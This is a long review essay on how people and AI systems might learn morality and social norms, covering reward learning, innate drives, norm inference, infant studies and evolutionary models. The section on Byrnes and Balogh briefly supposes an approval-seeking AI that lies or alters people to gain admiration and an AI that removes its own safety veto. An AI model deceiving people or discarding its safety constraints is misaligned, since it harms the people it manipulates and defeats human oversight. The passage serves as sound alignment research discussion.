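Spiteri (2026), in *How Markets Teach Us to Care about Strangers*, argues that markets supply many small pleasant surprises of the first kind. The theory is meant to explain two existing findings. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies divide money with an anonymous stranger, and those who depended more on markets gave more. Delia Baldassarri left 5,980 stamped letters around 188 Italian communities. Passers-by posted more of them where more people were in the labour force, whether the addressee's name was Italian or foreign.

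Spiteri and colleagues reproduced both patterns in simulations. Their market environments rewarded cooperation with strangers and their non-market environments rewarded exploitation, so the agents had little chance of learning anything else. The simulations show that the mechanism would be enough to produce the patterns, but not that it produced them in people. People in market towns may also have better courts or more schooling.

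If rewards are only benefits to oneself, a donor's concern for famine victims abroad cannot grow through this mechanism, because the victims will never give the donor an unexpected benefit. Spiteri and Lieder are working on a variant in which people learn from how their actions affected distant others, provided they attend to the effects and empathise with those people. Lieder's talk was to present evidence that attention does control this learning. In this variant, though, the reward is another person's welfare, so the learner must already care about it a little.

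### Can rewards teach principles?

Reward learning seems better suited to explaining habits than principles. A stored value can make someone recoil from pushing a man, but it gives her no reason she could give others and no way of noticing that she treats similar cases differently. It would also tend to make her comfortable with any practice that everyone around her rewards, yet people sometimes condemn such practices, as opponents of slavery did.

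The philosopher Peter Railton (2017), in an article also titled *Moral Learning*, replies that this underestimates what learning from experience can produce. A rat that has explored a maze forms a map of it. While the rat rests, its brain activity retraces routes it has taken and also traces short cuts it has never tried. Railton thinks people build models of the social world in a similar way and use them to simulate how an action would affect everyone involved. Because empathy brings other people's feelings into the simulation, people can use it to evaluate actions without taking any one person's point of view.

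Railton leaves morality undefined and lists features that moral thinking has across rival theories: it is impartial, general and consistent, doesn't rest on anyone's special authority, guides thought and action, and is concerned with who benefits and who gets hurt. He argues that if general learning can produce evaluations with these features, people need no innate moral faculty and can come to disagree with their own community. He also argues that the comparison with language counts against the nativists. An infant would have to pick out speech from other noise and work out what adults are referring to before an innate grammar could be of any use, and infants learn to do both without much instruction.

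This is a good answer to the objection that reward learning only produces habits. But the ability to simulate other people's feelings doesn't make anyone impartial, since a con man needs it too. Railton's account depends on the simulated pain of others being unpleasant in itself.

*Moral decision making on the fly* provides some direct evidence that feedback can teach rules. In two experiments, people learned new moral rules by making moral decisions and being told whether they were right. However, the experimenters chose the correct answers, and a learner of the kind Nichols describes could have inferred the rules from the same feedback.

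### A few innate reactions that train the rest

Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, has tried to specify the drives that reward learning needs. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his picture of the brain as two interacting subsystems. The learning subsystem starts out much like an untrained neural network and can learn almost anything. The steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired, supplies the rewards that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

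In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes four social rewards:

- Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering.
- Approval reward is the same reaction when the friend is thinking about you. It leads people to want credit and avoid blame, and eventually to take pride in being a certain kind of person.
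- Schadenfreude reward makes an enemy's suffering pleasant.
- Provocation reward makes people want to pick fights with their enemies.

These rewards are harder to explain than hunger. An innate circuit can respond to sugar on the tongue, but the thought "my friend thinks I was unkind" is built from concepts the child learned after birth. Her genes can't specify which pattern of brain activity will stand for her friend. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

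His solution starts with crude innate detectors for things like faces, ways of walking, the sound of speech and soft touch. When one of them responds to a mother's face, another circuit learns to predict that response from whatever is going on in the learning subsystem at that moment. Later, when the child thinks of her mother without seeing her, the circuit makes the same prediction, so the learned concept can now trigger the innate reaction. Because this works by generalisation, it can go wrong in both directions, and people may feel sorry for a teddy bear or feel nothing for a foreigner.

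Byrnes wants to use these drives as a starting point for a hypothetical future AI that learns the way the brain does, and whose programmers can write any reward function they like. An obvious objection is that human drives include spite and status-seeking. He would leave out schadenfreude and provocation. Status-seeking is harder to remove because, in his theory, it grows out of approval reward, which he wants to keep. A powerful machine that sought approval might lie to get it, or alter people to make them admire it more.

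Byrnes can't drop approval reward because sympathy alone would be worse. A machine that only wanted people to feel good might strap them to tables and put them on heroin drips. Approval reward adds respect for what people want and pride in following norms. Byrnes thinks sympathy must have some effect at a strength that doesn't overwhelm everything else, but he doesn't know what that strength is. He also worries that people may be honest partly because of the risk of getting caught, which would hardly restrain a machine far more capable than they are. He tentatively thinks that some people's pride in their honesty doesn't depend on that risk, and that a machine could develop the same pride if it innately disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things.

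Byrnes says that the ideas in the plan badly need scrutiny and admits that such a convoluted mechanism looks fragile. He hopes to find plans that seem "merely 'doomed' as opposed to 'super-doomed'".

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether an AI needs human drives. It argues that an AI's motivations only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets, whatever concepts and drives lie behind them. It concedes that this doesn't remove every worry about an AI with long-term goals, which might look for a harmful plan that its other motivations allow. Byrnes stays close to the human case because people have long experience of how human motives go wrong, and none of how an invented set would.

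### Teaching a network to bring water

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2025 that AI should have something like maternal instincts towards people. Balogh (2026) reversed the roles in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. A "mother" network trained a "child" network to prioritise other people's needs, and Balogh tested whether the child network still did so once the mother network was gone.

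The child lives in a very small simulated world where people sometimes ask for water. It can give someone water, work on its own task for a reward, do a faster version for a larger reward, or replace the water, which may be poisoned. It has two steps to meet each request. The outcome for the person scores 1 if no harm occurs, 0.2 for a missed request and 0 for poisoning, on a scale the child can't change.

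The child uses these grades, but never its own rewards, to learn a score for how acceptable each action is, taking into account what it will still be able to do afterwards. It may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring action if none do. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Working on its own task scores 0.2 because, although this does no immediate harm, it leaves too little time to replace the water and then serve it. The child must therefore replace the water, which is the only action that scores at least 0.5.

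Balogh shows why this has to be a veto. Suppose the program multiplied each action's reward by its acceptability instead. Bringing water earns a reward of 3 and has an acceptability of 1, while ignoring the request has an acceptability of 0.2. Looking only one step ahead, the child would ignore the request if its own task was worth more than 15. A veto would prevent this however large the reward was.

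One experiment added a second world, where the child chose words to say to someone. Networks with these protections caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes and completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word. Balogh deliberately set up further learning to push harmless and harmful replies closer together inside the network, but a rule that rejected any update that would blur the required judgements kept them apart.

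Training the mother revealed a problem much like the one with Nichols's biased samples. When she was trained only on what the child was currently doing, she seemed almost perfect, but her error over all possible situations and actions was 13–27%. Balogh fixed this by also having her evaluate actions the child hadn't chosen.

The result supports one part of the reward-learning view. Balogh proves that a learner whose rewards and inputs don't depend on what happens to other people will develop in exactly the same way whatever counts as harming them. Concern for others must therefore come from another source, which in people would be innate drives. But reward learning contributes little to the child's restraint, since the veto exists to keep rewards from influencing what the child may do. The guarantees also hold only if the child has a correct model of the consequences of its actions, and Balogh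 has no general result on whether the child would keep the veto if it could remove it.

The experiment also bypasses the symbol grounding problem, because the child receives a ready-made description of each situation. The description fits one of 27 roles and includes whether someone needs help, how much time is left and whether the water is safe. Balogh leaves to later work the problem of getting a network to recognise the same need in differently worded requests.

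## The view that norms are held in place by a community

People who move abroad soon learn whether to tip and how loudly to talk on a train by watching what others do and noticing what draws dirty looks. In the models covered so far, an individual learns from the evidence or rewards that other people supply. Gillian Hadfield gives other people a larger role. On her view, a norm lasts only as long as enough members of a group agree on what counts as a violation and respond when they see one. A moral learner therefore has to be able to help maintain the norm.

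### Why shared disapproval matters

Hadfield's *Alignment is social* describes norms and values as the equilibrium outcome of a system of behaviour. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing her behaviour while everyone else carries on as before. One of Hadfield's examples is a colleague who leaves the milk out in the office kitchen. Suppose leaving it out saves him 2 units of trouble, and each colleague who grumbles causes him 1. He will put the milk away if at least three of them grumble. But nobody wants to be the only one complaining, so each grumbles only if she expects others to. The office could settle into a state where everyone objects and the milk goes back in the fridge, or one where nobody objects and it stays out. The same people with the same preferences could end up in either state, so a newcomer who knew all their preferences still wouldn't know the norm.

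Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, modelled groups without police and showed that collective punishment alone can deter wrongful behaviour. Such a group needs a shared classification of acts as punishable or not, and enough members who will punish violations even when they aren't the victims. Punishment can be as mild as mockery or a refusal to do business. In a 2010 version of the paper, Hadfield and Weingast stress that a classification can coordinate punishment only if it is unambiguous. Small groups can settle doubtful cases by discussion, while larger ones come to rely on elders, and later on courts.

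In a research agenda published through the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, Hadfield and colleagues draw two conclusions about machines. The first is that machines must be able to predict what a community would accept, because that is how people fill the gaps in their instructions. The second is that machines will affect whether norms survive. For example, a shop that won't buy from suppliers who ignore court orders gives suppliers a reason to obey those orders. If software takes over the buying and chooses only on price and quality, suppliers lose that reason.

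### Working out the rules from apples nobody takes

A newcomer still has to find out what the rules are. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, proposed that people think of a norm as a hidden cause of behaviour shared by everyone in a place, whereas desires differ from person to person. They asked 200 Americans about two stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey may or may not ask Bailey to return it; the other was about littering. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after seeing someone break it, and more likely again after seeing someone object. Three models that combined norms with desires matched these judgements well, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. A model with norms alone had correlations of only 0.38 and 0.46. A model with desires alone reached 0.94 for the tray, as good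 as one of the combined models, but only 0.77 for littering.

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, turned this idea into simulated agents that learn norms and act on them. The agents live on a grid with apple orchards, private plots and a river. Apples grow back more slowly when the river is dirty or when few apples are left nearby. Each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", and some rules apply only to one role. An agent learns in four steps:

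1. It starts with 68 candidate rules, 31 of them prohibitions and 37 obligations, and gives each a probability of 0.05. Some are sensible, such as "if you're a cleaner and the river is more than 30% dirty, clean it". Others are pointless, such as "if you're facing north, don't move".
2. It assumes that the other agents all know the true rules and tend to follow them while pursuing their own interests.
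3. It compares how probable the others' latest actions would be with and without each rule, and updates the rule's probability by Bayes' rule. The 68 candidates could form about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets, so it saves time by updating each rule as if it were the only one.
4. It plans its own actions within the rules it believes in. Normally it collects apples without breaking any prohibition. When an obligation comes into force, it stops to fulfil it.

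In the simulation, an apple is worth 1 and breaking a prohibition subtracts 1. Suppose the possible rule is "don't take apples from someone else's plot", and an agent next to an apple on a neighbour's plot can only take it or leave it. If there is no rule, taking the apple is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0, so softmax with β = 1 gives a probability of 1/(1 + e), or about 0.269, that the agent leaves it. If the rule exists, both options are worth 0 and the probability is 0.5. Each apple left alone therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.5/0.269, or about 1.86.

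| Apples left alone | Odds for the rule | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 to 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 to 1 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 14 to 1 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 26 to 1 | 0.96 |

In one version of the program, an agent follows a rule once the rule's probability reaches 0.95, so this learner would start respecting other people's plots after the tenth apple. A single theft would then multiply the odds by 0.68, lowering the probability to just under 0.95, and the learner would stop following the rule. The real agents plan many steps ahead, so their figures would differ.

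The learner can draw this conclusion only because it knows that everyone wants apples. It would learn nothing from seeing a neighbour walk past a stone. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) recommends the same approach for AI agents, which could identify norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain.

### Newcomers, generations and a rule about facing east

In the first experiment, one newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five rules. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas earlier model-free learners had needed millions. The main exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, in which the newcomer's average confidence was only 0.4. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that the duty did not exist.

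The newcomer also came to believe in many rules that didn't exist. By the end it had learned 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real. With five real rules, that is roughly four correct beliefs out of thirteen. Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, and the newcomer couldn't tell them apart because it updated each rule separately. It inferred others from things that never happened. For example, the agents kept the river fairly clean, so nobody moved about while it was more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer concluded that doing so was forbidden. A child who treats the absence of an action as evidence of a rule can make the same mistake if nobody had the opportunity to do it.

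To see whether norms could outlive the agents who held them, Oldenburg and Tan gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a novice. The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. A novice cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Every ten steps, each agent also randomly chose which rules to follow, favouring those it believed in more strongly. An agent on its way to clean the river could therefore drop the obligation before it got there, leaving the others with less cleaning to observe.

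In the last experiment, three novice agents started with no shared rules and gradually converged on some. Each agent tried out rules it thought might exist, and the others took its behaviour as evidence for those rules and came to believe in them more strongly. Many of the resulting rules were useless, including one of the most frequent, which was that an agent facing east must not move.

When the five original rules were in force, the agents collected more apples in total and fewer orchards dried up. But no agent in these simulations punished another. The agents obeyed because the program penalized them for breaking any rule they believed in. Oldenburg and Tan reply that designers can often give a machine a motive to comply, so its main problem is learning the rules. That may be true of a single machine among people, but the simulations leave the enforcement half of Hadfield's account untested.

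### Why groups keep pointless rules

The Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, smoke every part of their arrows, including the feathers, and keep them warm. The men use only dark feathers and make far more arrows than they need. On nine hunting trips that ethnographers recorded, they carried 402 arrows and used 9. One man makes his arrows too long and decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

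Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, use this case to introduce what they call silly rules. A rule is important if following it gives someone else a direct material benefit, as with a speed limit, and silly if it doesn't, as with a dress code. People may take the silly rules they live by very seriously.

They argue that silly rules make enforcement legible, meaning easy to observe. Suppose membership of a group is worth having only if more than half of its members will punish serious violations. Such violations are rare, so members have few chances to see whether others will punish them. If people also object to the wrong feathers, members can easily check every day whether their neighbours still enforce rules.

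The researchers simulated groups of 100 agents in which 60% were punishers. They then made each member less certain of that share, as if she had seen only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. Her estimate is still 1.2/2, or 60%, but a single bystander who fails to punish lowers it to 1.2/3, or 40%, which gives her reason to leave. If nine in ten interactions concern silly rules, she will see about ten bystanders for every important case. If six of them are punishers, her estimate is 7.2/12, which is again 60%. About three-quarters of the groups with this many silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members, while groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilising. When only 40% of agents were punishers, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

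These benefits appeared only when silly rules placed little burden on members. In groups whose members were already confident about the share of punishers, the rules provided no useful information and their burden drove members away.

Silly rules might also give people practice at enforcement. In 2022, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, using neural networks that learned by trial and error. Eight agents at a time gathered berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous and, 100 time steps after an agent ate it, reduced the value of that agent's later berries to 1 point each. An agent could also zap another, in which case it lost 20 points and its target lost 35. In some conditions, eating a forbidden berry changed an agent's colour as the others saw it, and any agent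 that then zapped it gained a net 15 points.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the poison took effect too late for them to connect the two. They did learn when that berry was forbidden, and they learned faster when a harmless berry was forbidden too. The extra rule gave them more practice at chasing and zapping violators, which takes the same skill whichever rule is broken. Eating a forbidden berry earns 4 points and being zapped loses 35, so eating one becomes a net loss when the chance of a zap exceeds about 11%. Agents therefore had little reason to obey until others had become good at punishing.

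The extra rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. An earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), found that the benefit also depended on the number of agents, the number of kinds of berry and the delay before the poison took effect. In both versions, the experimenters chose the forbidden berries and built in the reward for punishing. This resembles medieval Iceland, where a "lawspeaker" declared the law and ordinary people enforced it. The results show how a group could learn to enforce rules it already has, but not where the rules came from or why people punish. The Knight First Amendment Institute agenda treats why people punish as an open question. They may have an innate taste for punishing, expect criticism if they don't punish, or want to show their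 support for the system.

### What AI designers would have to build

Under this agenda, designers have two goals, normative competence and normative compliance. A competent agent can detect sanctions, work out which of its actions caused them and adjust. Formally, each community has a classification of actions, a pattern of sanctions and a typical way of behaving. An agent is competent to within ε if, averaged over many communities, it does at most ε worse than an agent that knew all three from the start. ε can't be zero if some rules can be discovered only by breaking them.

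A competent agent might still break rules when nobody is looking. Compliance therefore means following the community's classification even when a violation would go unpunished. The agenda's measure of compliance is the number of punishable acts an agent commits, whether or not anyone notices, beyond those that members normally commit.

In one of its examples, an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer. One supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer for unpaid bills and wants the money before delivering again. Another supplier's salesperson sends emails disparaging a racial group or a political party. Communities could reasonably differ on what the agent should do about the emails. The agenda proposes new public bodies, called model specification institutions, in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write standards and produce example judgements.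 An agent could consult them while working. It would also have to take part in enforcement, for instance by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law.

Current language models seem to lack an important part of norm learning, the ability to tell the norms a community enforces from its members' other habits. In *Reading the Room*, Liu and Nalisnick (2026) placed models in simulated communities that admitted newcomers to a debate only if they followed an invented norm. When members also had odd habits that nobody enforced, the models copied the habits along with the norm, even when copying the habits carried a penalty. *NormGym* (2026) tests the same ability with 50 hidden norms in a grid world.

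A machine that can't tell an enforced rule from a habit will waste effort and may annoy people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it should also be able to tell important rules from silly ones. If it can't follow every rule in an emergency, it should break the dress code before the speed limit. They leave open whether machines should help to enforce silly rules. If a road had many self-driving cars that ignored small courtesies, human drivers might lose one way to tell whether others still cared about the rules.

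### Dress codes and torture

This account explains conformity well, but people also make moral judgements that don't depend on what their community enforces. Dahl and Srinivasan report that three- and four-year-olds typically think hitting would be wrong even if adults allowed it. Oldenburg and Tan's learner, by contrast, would lose confidence in a norm if enough people broke it. In the example above, ten apples left alone made it confident that taking them was wrong, but seventeen thefts would leave it less confident than it was at the start, and the calculation would be the same for a rule against torture.

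*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes a related distinction drawn by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who holds that people follow social norms on condition that others who matter to them do so or approve, but often consider moral norms unconditional. A tourist who learns that nobody in a town covers their head will happily take off her scarf. If she learns that the town's police torture suspects and nobody objects, she won't conclude that torture is acceptable there. But an ideal norm learner would give both local rules the same kind of support, and Köster's agents treated the poisonous berry and the harmless one as equivalent unless they had learned about the poison.

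Hadfield and colleagues could answer that the ban on torture is an important rule and the dress code a silly one, because torture has a victim and a bare head doesn't. This distinction helps a machine to set priorities, but it doesn't separate right from wrong. A law requiring people to return escaped slaves counts as important because it gives slave owners a direct material benefit, while a rule against mocking the dead may benefit nobody materially and so count as silly. To capture the moral difference, the definition would have to include who benefits and how much the rule harms others, which is closer to Kleiman-Weiner's weights than to an equilibrium.

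They could also deny that the line between morality and convention is as sharp as the objection assumes. For the Awá, bright feathers belong to the world of spirits and ancestors, and using them on an arrow is a moral matter. This is good evidence that communities can moralise almost anything, but it doesn't answer Dwyer's point that young children already treat moral rules and conventions differently.

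Moral criticism of one's own group is harder for this view to explain. The Knight First Amendment Institute agenda draws on Adam Smith, who thought that a moral person imagines how an impartial, well-informed spectator would judge her. She wants to avoid deserving blame, even when nobody would blame her. This motive goes beyond fear of punishment, but the agenda's measure of compliance only partly captures it. The measure compares an agent's acts with the community's own classification, so it can detect a hidden violation but not injustice in the classification itself. For example, a neighbour who secretly helped a runaway escape would get a worse score.

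A more promising reply is that criticism is part of how norms change. Critics often appeal to principles their community already accepts. Americans who fought for the right of all races to be served in shops could appeal to equal treatment, and once legislatures and courts had changed what counted as acceptable, people could begin to enforce the new rule. A critic needs normative competence to see which principles will persuade people and who has the authority to change a rule. Under the agenda, agents should also be able to distinguish deliberate deviations that contest a norm from ordinary mistakes. This explains much of how reform succeeds, but not why a reformer thinks the old rule was wrong before anyone agrees with her.

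Oldenburg and Tan suggest that people can reason about what a norm is for and how it affects each person. People might follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and agree on new rules when doing so is worth the effort. *Full-Stack Alignment* likewise proposes models of contractualist reasoning. An agent that could reason this way might condemn a rule that everyone around it enforced, on the grounds that the rule's victims could never have agreed to it. Its standard would then be what people could accept, and the community's behaviour would be only one piece of evidence about that.

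Hadfield and colleagues may not want machines to go that far. They write in their agenda that AI agents should leave people in charge of their own norms, and they don't envisage agents acting on their own political views. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that machines trained on old examples may perpetuate norms that people have abandoned. An agent that reads its surroundings as it works is less likely to do this, but it will also follow a community's norms as they become crueller. The agenda's safeguard is to tie agents to democratic institutions that respect everyone's equal worth. That is a moral choice about which communities a machine should learn from, and a learner that only reads equilibria could not have made it.

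## How much has to be built in

A newcomer who can pick up a community's norms already notices disapproval, minds it, and can usually work out what caused it. Every account so far starts with a learner who has something like these capacities, but the accounts differ in what else they build in. Mikhail adds a moral grammar, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add six principles, Byrnes adds a few social reactions, and Nichols adds nothing specifically moral. Psychologists have tried to settle how much is built in by testing babies, who have had the least time to learn.

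### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 the psychologist Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a circle with googly eyes that kept failing to climb a hill. Sometimes a triangle pushed it to the top, and sometimes a square pushed it back down. When the infants could then reach for either shape, 88% of the ten-month-olds and all of the six-month-olds chose the helper, according to *Are babies moral blank slates?* (Reinecke, 2025). *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (Hamlin, 2013) presented such findings as evidence for an innate moral core.

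Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks her colleagues accepted this too easily. In *Is morality a gadget?* (Heyes, 2019), she points out that the helper's scene ended with a cheerful bouncing movement and the hinderer's with a collision, so infants could have come to prefer the helper by association. Nobody noticed this for five years. By 2018, only 37% of the experiments by other researchers had found the preference.

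The ManyBabies consortium repeated the study on a much larger scale, with Hamlin as senior author. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, report that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and analysed data from 567. When the characters pushed a climber, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. When they pushed a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance, and the two figures did not differ reliably from each other.

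The percentages are consistent with 187 of 379 infants in the climber condition and 105 of 188 in the object condition. With 379 infants, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the result is hard to reconcile with a preference much above 55% in this version of the test, let alone 88%. But the infants' choices don't show that they told the characters apart, so they may not have followed the story, rather than been indifferent to it. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the effect in the hill test is weaker than earlier estimates, absent, or later to develop. Michael Frank, who founded ManyBabies, warned against assuming that the original finding was wrong.

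The change from a live puppet show to a video may not explain the ManyBabies result, though it is an obvious candidate. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, also used videos, which families watched at home, and found a strong effect. In their story, a bear drops a ball, and one rabbit rolls it back while another runs off with it. Of 24 infants, 22 looked longer at the helpful rabbit. The story, the infants' age and the measure all differed from the ManyBabies test, so any of these could explain the different results. Woo and colleagues add that a preference for helpful characters remains when researchers pool all the experiments, including the failures.

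In a second experiment, one rabbit acted the same way four times and then did the opposite once. Infants spent 54% of their looking time on the more helpful rabbit, which was not reliably above chance. Another planned analysis did find a preference. When the inconsistent act came first, the infants showed no sign of preferring the more helpful rabbit. Real parents and siblings are much less consistent than these rabbits, so an innate preference this fragile would not help a baby much in working out which people around her are kind.

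The preference may be about relationships rather than kindness. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, a 2026 study, supports the idea that infants treat helping as a clue to who cares about whom. That would fit Kleiman-Weiner's learner, which has to work out how much people value each other, better than a learner with built-in standards of good conduct.

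### Getting the preference from associations

Benton and Lapan (2021) built a neural network that learns only which things tend to go together. In five simulations, it reproduced the pattern of results in four papers by Hamlin and colleagues. On their account, infants have seen many agents act in step with others and many act against them, and have learned that they are more likely to interact with those who act in step. The helper moves with the climber, so infants reach for it. Powell and Spelke had already found that 12-month-olds reached for a character that imitated the climber, even when the actions were not social.

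The simulation shows that Hamlin's findings don't require moral knowledge, though infants may still have it. The explanation works only if a six-month-old has had enough of the right experience. Woo and colleagues object that infants expect a helpful character to keep helping even when its later actions look different, which would be hard to learn from simple associations. The network also accounts for a preference in the hill experiment that the 37 laboratories couldn't find, so both sides may be explaining an effect that doesn't exist.

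Sympathy is another candidate for the starting state, and Byrnes's plan depends on it. Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, which could be inborn sympathy, but Heyes thinks they learn the reaction by hearing themselves cry when they are upset. She describes a 1971 experiment in which newborns cried more at recordings of their own cries than at another newborn's, and less at the cries of a six-month-old. Adults can also unlearn such reactions quickly. In another experiment she cites, after grimacing just 16 times while seeing someone smile, people were more likely than others to grimace at a smile.

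If Heyes is right, sympathy could be universal without being innate, because every baby who cries also hears the crying and can learn to associate the sound with distress. A machine has no such experience unless its builders provide it.

### Is the capacity for norms inherited?

Babies could inherit machinery for learning norms even if they start with no moral preferences. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006 that they inherit such machinery, and Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, treats their model as the clearest statement of the idea. In their model, one mechanism detects behaviour that signals a norm and infers the rule. Another stores the rule and produces the urge to obey it and to punish people who don't. Both mechanisms are innate and deal only with norms, but the rules come from the community.

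Sripada and Stich relied on four observations. All known societies have norms, and norms affect survival and reproduction. Children aged three to five can already distinguish rules about what people must do from descriptions of what people usually do. Adults follow norms even when they have nothing to gain, for instance by tipping in a restaurant they will never visit again. Later studies found that three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something the wrong way, and that six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish an unfair division between other people.

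Heyes accepts most of this but denies that it is evidence for innate mechanisms. Reading is also important, but it is too recent for anyone to have inherited a mechanism for it. Societies with similar cooperation problems could have reached similar solutions independently. Early development is evidence of innateness only if children haven't had the chance to learn, and ethnographers have seen adults teach infants to share and help. Even the urge to comply for its own sake could be learned. A Victorian child who got smiles for standing up whenever an adult came in might eventually enjoy standing up without the smiles.

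On her own view, people inherit a tendency to attend to faces and voices, a greater sensitivity to social rewards, and larger general capacities for learning and memory. These help them learn anything from each other. Thinking explicitly about what is allowed or required is a "cognitive gadget", a skill that children build through social interaction and that cultural selection has shaped over generations. Children build it largely from what those around them say about how people ought to behave.

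Part of Heyes's evidence is that people often confuse what is usual with what is right. Researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group usually listened to one kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, saying things like "that's not allowed." Heyes argues that a mechanism dedicated to norms shouldn't produce this mistake throughout life. Her argument seems hasty, because what most people do is decent evidence of what the rules are, and an inherited mechanism might well use it. Oldenburg and Tan's simulated newcomer learned most of its rules that way.

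Her evidence about punishment is harder for nativists to answer. Bystanders in laboratory games often pay to punish a cheat. Outside the laboratory, they seldom sacrifice anything to punish others when nobody is watching, and people in small-scale societies rarely do so unless they or their relatives have suffered serious harm. A machine designer who copied the laboratory results would build in a stronger inclination to punish than people seem to have.

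The two sides also disagree about whether psychopaths learn normally outside morality. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, calls it untenable to claim that morality is entirely learned, partly because sociopaths reason and learn well but lack normal moral emotions. Heyes cites evidence that psychopaths have impaired general learning. If so, their moral deficits could be one symptom of a wider problem. The disagreement matters because a person who learned everything normally except morality would be good evidence that something specific to morality is built in.

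### A push towards some rules

*The evolution of moral belief* (Dale, 2022) defends a middle position, which Sripada had outlined earlier as the innate biases model. People inherit a general capacity to acquire norms of every kind, from marriage rules to which way to skate round a rink. They also inherit preferences and aversions that make some norms easier to adopt, but they don't inherit the norms themselves. Dale defends the model to support debunking arguments, which use the evolutionary origins of moral beliefs to question those beliefs, but the model doesn't depend on these arguments.

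The main example is incest. Unrelated children who grew up together in Israeli kibbutzim almost never married or had sexual relationships with each other, though nobody told them not to. Dale explains this as the misfiring of an innate aversion to sex with people one grew up with, who are usually relatives. Almost every recorded society has a rule against incest, but the rules vary. The Bedouin of Arabia encourage marriage between first cousins, while some societies forbid marriage within the whole tribe. An innate bias, with culture setting the details, would produce both the near-universal rule and its variations.

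Even a modest bias could have a large effect over many generations. Suppose that in each generation 2% of societies without a norm adopt it, and 2% of those with it drop it. In the long run, half of all societies will have it. If a bias doubles the adoption rate to 4% and halves the loss rate to 1%, the share rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. If it triples the original adoption rate and cuts the original loss rate to a third, the share is 90%.

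The same arithmetic works for a bias that children learn, or for a practical advantage that every society discovers. Dale acknowledges that all cultures control fire without having an instinct for it. The kibbutz findings are stronger evidence than universality because the aversion appeared there without any rule, although some researchers interpret them differently. But not wanting to marry someone is different from thinking that nobody may marry such a person. Dale's model relies on the general capacity for norms to turn the aversion into a rule, and Heyes's critique is aimed at that capacity.

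### What evolutionary models can establish

Researchers can't watch the human mind evolve, so they often use evolutionary game theory. They define a situation in which people's choices affect each other, give each outcome a payoff, and let strategies with higher payoffs spread. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma. With O'Connor's figures, the payoffs to you are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
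|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting pays better whatever your partner does, yet two defectors get less than two cooperators. Cooperation can still evolve if cooperators meet each other often enough. Suppose a fraction r of meetings are between players of the same type and the rest are random, and let x be the share of cooperators in the population. The average payoffs are then:

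- Cooperators: 2r + 2(1 − r)x
- Defectors: 1 + 2(1 − r)x

Cooperators do better whenever r is above one half. r rises when relatives live together, and when people remember who cheated them or gossip about it.

O'Connor stresses that such a model explains behaviour but not the psychology behind it. Love of one's family, fear of gossip or a rule against cheating could each produce the same cooperation. To learn anything about moral emotions from the model, researchers need other evidence of which emotions people have and what those emotions make them do.

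She uses guilt to show how to combine the two. Guilt makes people apologise, make amends and accept punishment, all at some loss to themselves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one accidental defection can lock two well-meaning players into endless retaliation. An apology can end this, but a cheat could apologise too and then defect again, so apologising has to involve a loss. Suppose ten rounds remain. With the payoffs above, a sincere player gains 10 by returning to cooperation, while a cheat who defects at once gains only 2. An apology that lowers the player's payoff by between 2 and 10 is therefore worth making only for the sincere player.

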